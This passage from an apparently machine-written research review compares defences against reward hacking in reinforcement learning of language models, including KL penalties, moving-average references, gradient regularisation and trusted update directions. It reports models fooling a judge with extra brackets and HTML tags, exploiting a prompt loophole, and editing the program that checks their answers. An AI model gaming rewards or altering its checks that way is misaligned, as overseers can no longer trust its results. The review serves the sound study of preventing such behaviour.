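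They also tested whether weakening the penalty was enough without resetting the reference. Keeping the original reference and dividing τ by the round number should give the same sequence of optimal policies as resets. It did better than a constant penalty but worse than resets. This supports their view that the path of training matters, although their mathematical argument assumes continuous actions and does not strictly apply to text. The gold score also does not count rare harmful responses, which a trusted reference is most useful for preventing.

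Other researchers reset the reference to rescue unstable runs. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) did so when scores on programming problems suddenly dropped or the KL divergence spiked. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that refreshing the reference weakens the anchor to the base model. It describes runs in which reward rises steadily while the divergence grows and performance on held-out tests falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. If the reference is meant to preserve the base model's abilities, *What Broke & Why* recommends keeping it fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping training earlier.

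### References that follow a moving average

A reference can also follow the policy gradually. In *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), Zhang and Ba use a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference. At each step, the average keeps a fraction η of its old value.

Their equations show how much this restrains the policy. Consider one direction in weight space, where the reward pulls with a constant gradient g. Let s be the learning rate and λ the rate at which the KL penalty's pull grows with distance. The gap between the policy and its reference settles at

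s · g / (1 − η + sτλ).

After that, the two move together at (1−η)/(1 − η + sτλ) times the speed the policy would have without a penalty. With η = 0.99 and sτλ = 0.09, this is 10% of full speed. A fixed reference would stop the policy at a distance of g/(τλ). The moving average only slows the drift, and the divergence shown on the training dashboard stays constant while the policy keeps moving away from the original model.

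That freedom may help a model learn new skills. Zhang and Ba combined the moving average with a more accurate estimate of the KL penalty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on olympiad mathematics rose from 50.8% to 53.9%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's score on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, rose from 29.7% to 45.8% when using a search engine. These gains come from both changes together. The tasks had fairly reliable rewards, so the results provide little evidence about reward hacking.

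A fixed anchor matters more when the reward is less reliable. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which trains image generators, reports that its moving reference drifts away from the pretrained model and raises the risk of reward hacking. The method therefore adds a KL penalty towards the pretrained model. The penalty is weaker for low-reward samples, which need larger corrections, and stronger for high-reward samples, which may result from reward hacking.

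### Comparing KL anchoring with other defences

Ackermann and colleagues also tried to reach flat regions directly. Their gradient regularisation subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the gradient from the training objective, with no reference at all. They compared it with the other methods on general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano judged how often responses beat reference answers, and on school mathematics, where a small language model scored the answers during training:

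| Defence | Instructions, 0.5B model | Instructions, 1.5B | Instructions, 3B | Mathematics, 0.5B | Mathematics, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | – | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The mathematics columns give true accuracy. Without a defence, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 1.9%, down from 37.5% before training. In a similar run, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented most of this damage in the larger model, but gradient regularisation did better in every column. However, resets did slightly better than gradient regularisation in a repeat of the instruction test with a more accurate reward model.

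A harder test reversed part of that result. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems whose prompts contained an exploitable loophole. Their method first trains briefly on clean examples and finds the main directions in which the weights change. During reinforcement learning, it then projects every update onto those trusted directions and discards the rest. They measured true reward with the loophole removed:

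| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, 1 kept | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Trusted directions, 5 kept | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Trusted directions, 10 kept | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

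Sharpness-aware minimisation also favours flat regions. Both flatness methods delayed the collapse, but only the trusted directions prevented it over the two passes. All the runs also had a KL penalty, but it was weak (τ = 0.001) and did not stop the hacking on its own. At that strength, the optimal policy can make a response e¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely for one extra point of reward. Deng and colleagues did not test a stronger penalty, which might have prevented the collapse but reduced learning.

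That drawback depends on the reference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that staying close to a poor reference limits how good the policy can become, while weakening the penalty lets the policy exploit the reward's errors. Trusted directions have a similar weakness because they depend on clean examples that show the right kind of improvement.

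Cleaning the starting model's training data can be more effective than restraining the model later. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues gave models arithmetic puzzles and let them edit the program that checked their answers. About 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples, which came from a stronger model, showed cheating. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on these examples hardly cheated at first, but after reinforcement learning it cheated in 96% of its responses.

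Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies but did not test a stronger KL penalty. Prompts forbidding the model to edit the checker reduced cheating but made the model much worse at solving the puzzles, and the strictest prompt cut true reward to zero. Penalising detected cheating worked better and let true reward keep improving. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked best. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model reached a true reward of about 0.78.
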